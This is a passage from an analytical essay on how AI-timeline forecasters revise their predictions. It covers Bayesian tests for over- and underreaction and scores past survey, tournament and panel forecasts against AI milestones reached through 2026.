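There is a stronger case that the AI Futures revision of November 2026 was a response to evidence. Before METR's report came out, the group had already published a model that gave probabilities to different rates of progress, so it could not adjust its expectations afterwards to make the result look surprising. METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research also bears directly on the milestone the group revised.

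The link is weaker for their other November forecast, a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's evidence mostly concerns well-defined tasks, and many office jobs seem less well defined, more like running a café. The forecast also assumes that automated researchers would quickly overcome AI's weaknesses at such work.

The authors published five days after METR did, so it is too early to tell whether the revision will last. A good test would be to repeat METR's assessment at Anthropic and run it at another leading company. If the speed-up turned out to be closer to 1.3 than 1.7, the authors should move their dates later again, as they did in 2025.

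## Testing whether forecasters moved too much or too little

Forecasters can respond to real evidence and still revise by the wrong amount. We can't measure that error directly, because nobody knows what the correct forecast for HLMI was in 2022 or 2023. But probability theory limits how a rational person's beliefs can change over time, and economists have used those limits to build tests that don't require knowing the correct forecast.

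### How large a justified revision can be

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow. A company then releases a model of a kind that is three times as likely to appear this year if progress is fast. The researcher's odds of fast progress were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies them by three, giving 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

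The researcher's belief has correctly more than doubled after a single release. A critic who calls this an overreaction would have to dispute the factor of three. If the release were only 1.5 times as likely under fast progress as otherwise, the researcher should have raised the belief only to 27%.

### Why revisions should average zero

Before the year began, the same researcher could have worked out where their belief might go. Say the release had a 60% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of the release was then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%. With the release, the belief rises to 43%. Without it, the belief falls to 0.08 / 0.72 = 11%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, comes to

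0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 20%,

which is the belief the researcher started with.

The first product is the chance that progress is fast and the release happens (12%), and the second is the chance that progress is fast and the release doesn't happen (8%). Those are the only two ways for progress to be fast, so their probabilities must add up to today's 20%. The same argument works for any number of possible news items. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if the expected next value always equals the present one. A researcher who expected their forecast to average 30% next year would already have reason to say 30%.

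Rational forecasters expect their next revision to be zero on average. They can sometimes predict its direction, although people often say they can't. The researcher above has a 72% chance of moving down, but the less likely move up is larger. Even a long drift in one direction can be rational. A reader of *Is Metaculus slow to update*, an analysis of the forecasting site, gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it falls every day, to 41% after five days and to nothing after ten.

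The averaging rule still excludes some beliefs. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. Someone at 1% who saw a 60% chance of ending up at 2% would have an expected future belief of at least 1.2%, and should move there now. The essay applies this to people who become more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. Their reaction makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they already expected much better models, their earlier estimates should have taken those models into account. The same applies to people who shorten their timelines at every release.

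### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the averaging rule to measure when people change their minds too much. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

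The proof takes one line of algebra. If the belief goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. In the example above, both quantities come to about 0.02. Uncertainty doesn't have to fall every time. The release raises it from 0.16 to 0.24, because 43% is closer to 50% than 20% is, but the more likely outcome lowers it to 0.10.

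No uncertainty remains once the truth is known, so someone who starts at 20% should expect 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of total movement from the first forecast to the final answer. Suppose this person's forecasts for one event run 20%, 50%, 20%, 50%, 20%. Each of the four changes adds 0.3² = 0.09, so the movement is 0.36. That is more than twice what the forecaster should have expected over the life of the question, yet their uncertainty is still 0.16.

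One such path suggests, but doesn't prove, that the forecaster is irrational. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay shows how to calculate the maximum probability of this kind of oscillation. A rational belief of 20% can rise to 50% with a probability of at most 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%, because anything higher would push the average future belief above 20%. Likewise, a belief of 50% can fall to 20% with a probability of at most 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, by the same reasoning applied to the chance that the event doesn't happen. The whole path, with two rises and two falls, can therefore have a probability of up to (0.4 × 0.625)², or one in sixteen. Among 15 rational forecasters following unrelated questions, the chance that at least one would show this pattern could be as high as 62%.

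Augenblick and Rabin also give a formula for a limit that covers every possible path. For a single forecaster who starts at 20%, a tester could reject rational updating with 95% confidence only after movement of about 2.2, equivalent to 25 swings of 30 percentage points. The formula is deliberately cautious, but their more powerful test, which pools many beliefs, also needs a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb.

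Random error in the answers also counts as movement. If a person's reported probability varies randomly around their real belief with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each revision adds an average of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 of excess movement. Twelve monthly revisions would add 0.06, over a third of the total movement the person at 20% should expect.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the pooled test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. This was partly a personal habit, since the same people tended to revise their forecasts a lot across questions. The 20% figure is the best available estimate of how much trained, motivated forecasters over-revise, though it comes from questions that resolved soon.

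### Applying the rule to dates

A series of predicted dates is harder to test than a series of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however much it swings, could be very likely for some rational forecaster, because a remote chance of an extreme outcome can balance almost any pattern of ordinary changes. A tester also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was about a date to judge whether it has moved too much.

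Predicted dates should move even without any news. If the yearly chance of HLMI is constant, the date moves one year later for each year without it. A yearly chance of 2.8%, which corresponds to the 24-year median wait in the 2023 survey, gives an average wait of about 35 years. Each year, there is a 97.2% chance that the expected date moves one year later and a 2.8% chance that HLMI arrives, which moves the date 34 years earlier. These balance, so the averaging rule holds even though the forecaster will almost always see the date move later.

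The forecast date therefore moves earlier only after a surprise large enough to outweigh the slippage. On this assumption, the 2022 forecast of 2060 should have become about 2061 by October 2023. The survey reported 2047, so the shift to explain is about 14 years rather than the 13 between the two published forecasts. The slippage is smaller for forecasters who think HLMI is very unlikely before some later decade, because they learn almost nothing from an uneventful year.

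Medians don't have to follow the averaging rule. A forecaster might think one research approach has a 60% chance of working and delivering HLMI in 2030, and that otherwise HLMI will come in 2060. The median is then 2030. If an experiment next year will settle whether the approach works, the median has a 60% chance of staying at 2030 and a 40% chance of moving to 2060. On average, it will move 12 years later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The mean date does follow the rule, because it starts at 2042 and has a 60% chance of moving 12 years earlier and a 40% chance of moving 18 years later, which average to zero.

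Averages across people can break the rule for a different reason. Suppose half of a survey's respondents hear about an important result in March and the other half in June, and each raises their probability by 20 points on hearing it. The average rises by ten points in March and another ten in June. Anyone watching the average could have predicted the second rise, even though each respondent updated correctly on what they knew. And when a new survey wave brings in new respondents, the difference between its average and the previous wave's isn't anyone's revision, so the rule doesn't apply.

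The safest approach is to convert dates into probabilities for one fixed year. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI roughly a 35% chance by 2047, and the 2023 respondents gave it 50%. If these were one person's views, the movement, or squared change in probability, would be 0.15² = 0.0225, and uncertainty would have risen by the same amount. The pooled test needs a total movement of 3, which would take more than 130 revisions of that size.

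### Tests of forecast efficiency

Economists faced this problem earlier with forecasts of growth, inflation and oil prices. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available at the time. A weaker version requires only that forecasters make full use of their own past forecasts, so one revision should not help predict the next. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, forecasters are underreacting, taking several steps to reach a number they could have reached at once. If downward revisions tend to follow upward ones, they are overreacting and then correcting.

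The test requires repeated forecasts of the same event, such as growth in one particular year. AI milestones suit this requirement, and the test can be run before the outcome is known. Nordhaus found that revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, which is strong evidence of underreaction. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) suggests that forecasters underreact partly because they dislike appearing inconsistent and so avoid large, rapid changes. They may also drift toward the consensus.

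Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko later popularised a related test that does use outcomes. It asks whether the latest revision predicts the remaining error:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast).

If b is 0.5 and forecasters raise their inflation forecast by one point, inflation tends to come in half a point above the new forecast. A positive b means forecasters underreacted, and a negative b means they overreacted. In a group average, a positive b may only mean that news spreads slowly from person to person. But when the economist Jeff Fuhrer examined individual answers to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers, he found that individuals significantly underreacted too.

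Evidence from forecasting platforms is more mixed. *Is Metaculus slow to update* tested whether daily changes in the site's median were correlated on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On most of them, a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next, probably because a few forecasts can move the median sharply when there are few forecasters. On the questions with the most forecasters, a rise was slightly more likely to precede another rise (a correlation of roughly 0.1), but the analyst was not fully convinced that this effect was real. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* found that forecasts with more updating were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of 0.26 with the error score). Forecasters may have overreacted on those questions, or the questions may have been harder.

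### What the AI record shows

The same tests give contradictory answers for AI forecasts.

| Series | Successive changes in the predicted date | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 to 2023 | 1 year earlier, 13 earlier | Same direction |
| FAOL, 2016 to 2023 | 26 years later, 48 earlier | Reversal |
| Metaculus, 2020 to 2026 | 15 years later, 11 earlier, 3 later, 8 earlier, 2 later | Reversal every time |
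| AI Futures Project, December 2025 to November 2026 | Later, earlier, slightly earlier, earlier | One reversal, then the same direction |

The HLMI dates suggest that forecasters moved too little and the FAOL dates suggest that they moved too much, although both come from the same surveys. Either pattern could be chance, because each row has only one pair of revisions to compare, and two random changes go in the same direction half the time.

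The Metaculus series looks like stronger evidence because its five changes alternate in direction, which random changes would do only one time in sixteen. But the series combines figures from more than one question, and the forecasters kept changing. Writers also tend to quote the highs and lows of a series, which alternate by definition. A fair test would use the full daily history of one question.

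The result also depends on how often the forecasts are sampled. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (the April 2026 comparison from the previous section) tracks 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, at four dates. Between those dates the forecasts generally reversed direction, but the AI Futures Project's updates within 2026 all moved in the same direction.

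Fifteen forecasters at four dates could supply at most 45 revisions, but they share so much of their evidence that the data contain something closer to three, one for each interval between dates. Three revisions form only two consecutive pairs, and both pairs would be reversals by chance one time in four.

Two cases allow a direct comparison with outcomes. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath rose by about 40 points after o3 and ended up about 10 points too high, which suggests overreaction. LEAP's eighth wave suggests underreaction. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's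 Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December had already happened.

The experts' forecast also implied that time horizons would double about every seven months, slower than both Kokotajlo's old and new estimates. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast is what we would expect if they had not fully accounted for the recent trend. Still, this evidence comes from one question about one measure, and a single large model produced the surprise.

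### Opinion following mood

Some observers think AI forecasts change mainly because the mood in the field changes. The strongest evidence is Wiblin's observation that forecasters changed direction together in 2025 and again in 2026, while the measured trend did not. A forecaster who relied on that trend would have had little reason to revise their forecast in either direction.

One possible psychological explanation for excess movement is base-rate neglect, which Augenblick and Rabin describe as giving too little weight to what one already believed. People who do this treat the latest news as most of the evidence, so they move too much and end up less certain than they should be. A disappointing release makes them discard what they learned from the previous good one, and the next good release reverses them again. The Metaculus dates fit this description, at least superficially, since the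 median was around 2032 in 2020 and 2033 in early 2026, with swings of more than a decade in between.

Some forecasters also seem able to guess how their views will change next. The FutureSearch comparison notes that good Bayesians can't predict the direction of their updates, but its author admits to having a feeling about which way the next one will go. If that feeling is right on average, the forecast should already have moved in that direction.

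### Learning from evidence that comes in bursts

The opposing view is that forecasts change suddenly because the evidence arrives suddenly. AI companies spend months training a model and then release it on a single day, so outsiders learn little for a while and then a lot at once. A forecaster who moved smoothly under those conditions would be making a mistake. If the researcher at 43% later saw a disappointing result that was three times as likely under slow progress as under fast progress, the correct forecast would be 20% again. An observer would see the forecast rise and then fall straight back, although both revisions were right.

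The shared timing doesn't prove that forecasters were copying one another's mood, because people who see the same strong evidence should move together. A steady capability index doesn't prove that they overreacted either. They may have been responding to how useful AI agents were in practice, which changed much less steadily. A forecast date may also move by several years when the underlying probabilities change by only a few percentage points.

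Professional economic forecasters usually revise their forecasts too little, which arguably adds to the case that AI experts do too. The LEAP panel's time-horizon forecasts also look too cautious. If AI experts resemble economists, the large revisions of 2023 and 2026 may have been late corrections rather than overreactions.

Both accounts could be right about different revisions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence, such as a demonstration, a benchmark score or a flat product launch. Forecasters probably overreact to this news and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds. That would produce many small reversals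 and a slow response to big events, and a test that pooled all the revisions might detect neither error.

### Predictions for the next waves

If mood drives the forecasts, a quiet or disappointing year should push dates later by much more than the passing of time alone would, and the next exciting release should move them earlier again. The range between people's 10% and 90% dates should stay about as wide. If forecasters are learning, their revisions should last until new evidence arrives, and their uncertainty should shrink on average. If they are learning too slowly, their dates will keep moving in the same direction even without new surprises.

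The 2023 ESPAI curve, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, provides a baseline. If 2027 ends without HLMI, a single person who held that view and learned nothing else would move their median to the year when the old curve reaches 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55), which is somewhere between 2050 and 2057. If a survey at that point still reported a median of 2047, it would mean that respondents had seen evidence of faster progress, even though the median had not changed.

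LEAP's repeated question about AI's effect on society would allow a better test, because Augenblick and Rabin's rule still holds if movement and uncertainty are added up across all the levels of the scale. If a panelist's probabilities for levels 7, 8 and 9 change from 40%, 40% and 20% to 20%, 50% and 30%, the movement is 0.06, but total uncertainty falls by only 0.02, from 0.64 to 0.62. The Forecasting Research Institute could already calculate this for all 264 people who answered twice. Even if movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty on average, that would not prove that the panelists overreacted, because they all lived through the same year, and one surprising year can make every rational forecaster move more than expected.

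A third round would help with this problem because the institute could compare panelists with each other, which would remove the effect of news that reached everyone. If the panelists who raised their forecasts most between 2025 and 2026 move back toward the rest, they either overreacted or gave noisy answers. If their forecasts rise even further above the rest, the panel as a whole may have been slow to update.

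The AI Futures Project's forecast can be checked sooner. Someone who gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027 should expect 0.24 of movement before the answer is known. Three swings between 60% and 30% would exceed that. One such record would not settle the dispute, so the best evidence is a record of many unrelated short-term questions on which the same forecasters update often.

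## Scoring earlier forecasts against what happened

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score the 2047 forecast yet. But the researchers who made it also predicted dates for dozens of smaller milestones, and enough of these have now been reached to test the surveys. Some questions from tournaments and panels have also been resolved.

ESPAI has covered 32 narrow tasks since 2016 and added seven more in 2023. The table covers seven tasks with fairly clear outcomes and gives the year by which each survey's respondents expected a 50% chance of success.

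| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier | 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026, at least in part |
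| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | – | – | 2050 | 2026 |
| Build a website that handles payments | – | – | 2028 or earlier | By early 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 and 2022 dates are median answers that Alexander compiled in *Through a Glass Darkly*, while the 2023 dates come from the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues. Because the methods differ, small differences along a row mean little. For 2016, the averaged curves of Grace, Salvatier and colleagues give 8.2 years for the Python task and 9.6 for the essay, while Alexander's medians are 10 and 7.

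Alexander also gives the outcomes for Python, the essay and laundry. For the Putnam contest, the clearest evidence is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human scored 90. No single event marks when AI became able to build the payment website, but by early 2026 programmers were letting coding agents do substantial projects on their own.

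The scoring of several rows depends on the milestone's exact wording. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be met up to a year before anyone demonstrates it, and a task may look infeasible only because no lab has tried it. AI systems have proved many results that mathematicians had already proposed, but the theorem milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems.

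### Long-unsolved problems in mathematics

The 2023 survey asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". Each of the seven Millennium Prize problems carries a million-dollar reward. Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 27 years, the longest for any of the 39 tasks.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

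Whether the Riemann proof counts depends on the question. On LEAP, experts forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040, so a proof found with AI's help counts. The proof meets the ESPAI milestone only if the AI needed no further human input. But that milestone requires solving only one problem from a long list, so AI has probably reached it anyway, given the hundreds of other solutions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it can stay open long after a proof is finished.

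The forecasts for these three questions look very different, but most of them imply that success by now was unlikely:

- ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% chance by 2050. If the yearly chance is constant, this implies about 7% by September 2026.
- LEAP's median expert gave 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. On the same assumption, this also implies about 7% by September 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 81% for the top quarter of experts and 30% for the bottom quarter.
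- The 17 forecasters on Metaculus had a median of December 2035, but they gave about a 26% chance of success before 2030, even with the stricter conditions.

Todd, who had expected fast progress, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

AI researchers as a group were moving the other way. AI Impacts ran another ESPAI wave in December 2024 and posted the results in September 2026. According to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem was about 2054, four years later than the 2023 estimate, and it happened less than two years after the survey.

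### Why a median year is not a hit or a miss

The 2050 forecast is better judged by the probability it gave to success by 2026 than by the 24-year gap, because its median gives a 50% chance to all the earlier dates together, including 2026. The median alone doesn't show the probability of success by 2026, so the 7% above depends on an assumption about the rest of the curve. This is another reason to follow Adamczewski and report more than one point.

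Counting early and late arrivals across many milestones is better, but it can still mislead. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel forecasts 100 unrelated milestones, each with a median wait of ten years and the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened yet. After three years, about 1 − 0.5^(3/10) = 19% of them should have happened. No milestone can be late until ten years have passed, so an analyst who looks only at those 19 would find that all of them came early and might wrongly conclude that the panel was far too cautious.

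The 2023 survey is now three years old, so any list of its successes has this problem. A fair test means choosing a date, calculating the probability each forecast gave of reaching its milestone by then, and scoring every milestone, including the ones that haven't been reached.

### Scores for the 2016 and 2022 surveys

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, an analyst at the research group Rethink Priorities scored the experts' forecasts for all 32 tasks in February 2023. The analyst judged that 10 of the tasks had happened, while the forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the experts got the overall pace about right.

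The experts were worse at judging which tasks AI would manage first. Someone who gave every task the same 9-in-32 chance would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Their ranking did contain some information, because the score worsened to 0.31 when the analyst randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. But their confident mistakes cancelled out most of the benefit. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

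The score also depends on a few debatable judgments. The analyst at first found no good evidence that AI could write a high-scoring school essay, then agreed with a commenter that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could. Counting the essay as a success would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from assigning every task the same probability.

Alexander reached a similar conclusion about the 2016 survey by counting six milestones that came early and six that came late. Only one fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range. The experts had expected AI to beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2022. It hadn't, probably because no major lab had seriously tried.

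The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. He counted within about a year of the survey, so hardly any milestones had had time to be late. But eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of happening. If the forecasts were calibrated, only about three of 32 milestones would ever come that early.

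Some of the eight milestones had already happened when the survey went out. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would include a task AI could already do, and read the question as something harder. This can't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those were between four and ten years.

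Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard task, regardless of when they are asked. The 2016 answers support this, since the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. Ten years turned out to be a good estimate for medium-hard tasks in 2016 but a bad one in 2022. If Alexander is right, luck was a big part of why the 2016 survey scored well.

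A better test became possible in the summer of 2026, ten years after the 2016 survey. Half of the respondents had estimated the probability that AI would be able to do each task within ten years. Scoring both halves' answers against what happened would help show which question format is more accurate.

### The superforecasters' record

Superforecasters have a much longer scored record, but little of it concerns AI. It began with a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on elections, wars, treaties and economies. Most questions resolved within a year. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

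The project called the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters, and about 70% of them kept that rank from one year to the next. If their success had been pure luck, almost none would have. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before a question resolved than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days. This is strong evidence of skill on questions that resolve within a year, but much weaker evidence of skill at predicting a milestone decades away, where forecasters get no feedback to learn from.

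AI questions may also be harder to forecast. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The site's forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Those 56 are a small sample, and they may have been unusually hard questions.

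In February 2026, superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that they scored 0.40 on questions taken from prediction markets, while the best AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, and it acknowledges that most questions resolved so far were short-term. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions.

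### Frequent small updates

The IARPA tournament also produced the best evidence on how skilled forecasters revise their predictions. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from the tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less skilled forecasters tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

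People who updated in small steps were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, and someone who starts close to the truth has less far to move. People who updated often also looked at more information. The pattern is therefore mainly useful for recognising skilled forecasters before their questions resolve, and it doesn't mean that a forecaster can become accurate by taking smaller steps.

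This finding doesn't show that a 13-year revision in AI timelines is a sign of poor forecasting. The study followed individuals' probabilities, while ESPAI's dates come from different people each time and make changes in probability look larger than they are. Evidence about AI also often comes in bursts that justify large revisions, unlike the steady flow of news relevant to a question about next month's election.

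The finding is more useful for forecasters who publish regular updates, such as the AI Futures Project, or for LEAP's panelists if the organisers repeat more questions. Even then, someone would need to test separately whether small steps are linked to accuracy on AI questions.

### XPT forecasts for 2025

The XPT, held in 2022, included four short-term questions about AI, and its organisers published the results in September 2025 (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Three were about the best scores by June 2025 on standard benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

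| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these figures are best read as the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions, because results would land above the forecast median as often as below it. Both groups averaged well under 50%, so both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

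These are only four questions, and the same improvements in language models drove the outcomes of all four. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI, the organisers found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. The results therefore suggest that the experts knew more about AI, but not that they were better forecasters in general. The results also don't show who was right about the long term. People with accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others.

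### AI Digest forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey covered a single year, so all its questions have been resolved or dropped. The results below are from Epoch AI. The starting values include o3's scores where they exist.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
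| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. Binksmith and colleagues had called the respondents bullish about RE-Bench for expecting AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance within a year, and that forecast proved correct. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by coincidence, because the overall median combined forecasts from before o3 that were too low with later ones that were too high.

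The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, where they were too low. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also expected public concern to rise far more than it did.

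They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would have scored.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on one-year benchmark forecasts as people who expected it later, so we can't use a good record on those forecasts to decide whose HLMI date to believe.

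### LEAP forecasts and Todd's comparison

Results for several LEAP questions set for the end of 2026 or later have already passed the forecast values. In May, a model came close to the 80% time horizon that experts had expected by December. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it was also close to the superforecasters' median forecast of 3.5 hours and had passed the public's forecast of 3 hours. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours was on track.

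The panel's 2025 forecasts seem to have underestimated progress even more. Todd, who joined the panel that August, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also higher than most, at 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. The miss was smaller for the share of work tasks done with AI's help. Most panelists expected 4% at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

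From results like these, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did somewhat better. He finds that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025 and 2026, at least for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. The XPT results also support this. But the size of the error is harder to judge, for three reasons.

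A forecast for December 2026 can already count as an underestimate in October of that year if AI has passed it, but it can't count as an overestimate until the year ends. The same is true of forecasts for 2030 and 2040. Todd's list includes several questions of this kind, so it will tend to make forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than a list of questions whose deadlines have passed would.

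The questions also overlap. FrontierMath, the Millennium problem, the programming test and the time horizon all depend heavily on the same improvement in AI reasoning, so four misses on them are closer to one large surprise than to four separate failures.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. The AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and were nearly exact on two other benchmarks. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. Events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, although it too underestimated revenue. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

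The verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison. They mostly made statements in interviews and essays without giving probabilities, so they have no Brier score to compare with LEAP's. People are also more likely to remember a bold statement that came nearly true than one that didn't. Wladawsky-Berger notes that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, so most of the period for their most important forecast is still ahead.

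The ranking of the other groups may already be out of date. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected an 8-hour time horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. They also gave a slightly earlier year for AGI and had raised their estimate of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts. If superforecasters were the slowest group in 2025, they seem to have corrected their forecasts more than any other group since then.

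Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when they usually follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems on a test, and the odds of solving a problem double every few months. After one doubling the score is 4%, and a straight line through those two points reaches 12% after five doublings. The actual score would be about 40% by then, and over 90% after nine doublings.

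FrontierMath roughly followed this path. The best score rose from 2% to 41% in 13 months, during which the odds doubled about five times. It then rose to 94% in the next nine months, during which the odds doubled about four and a half times. Much of the apparently sudden leap in 2026 therefore continued the earlier pace, with some acceleration.

### Whether forecasts became more accurate as they moved

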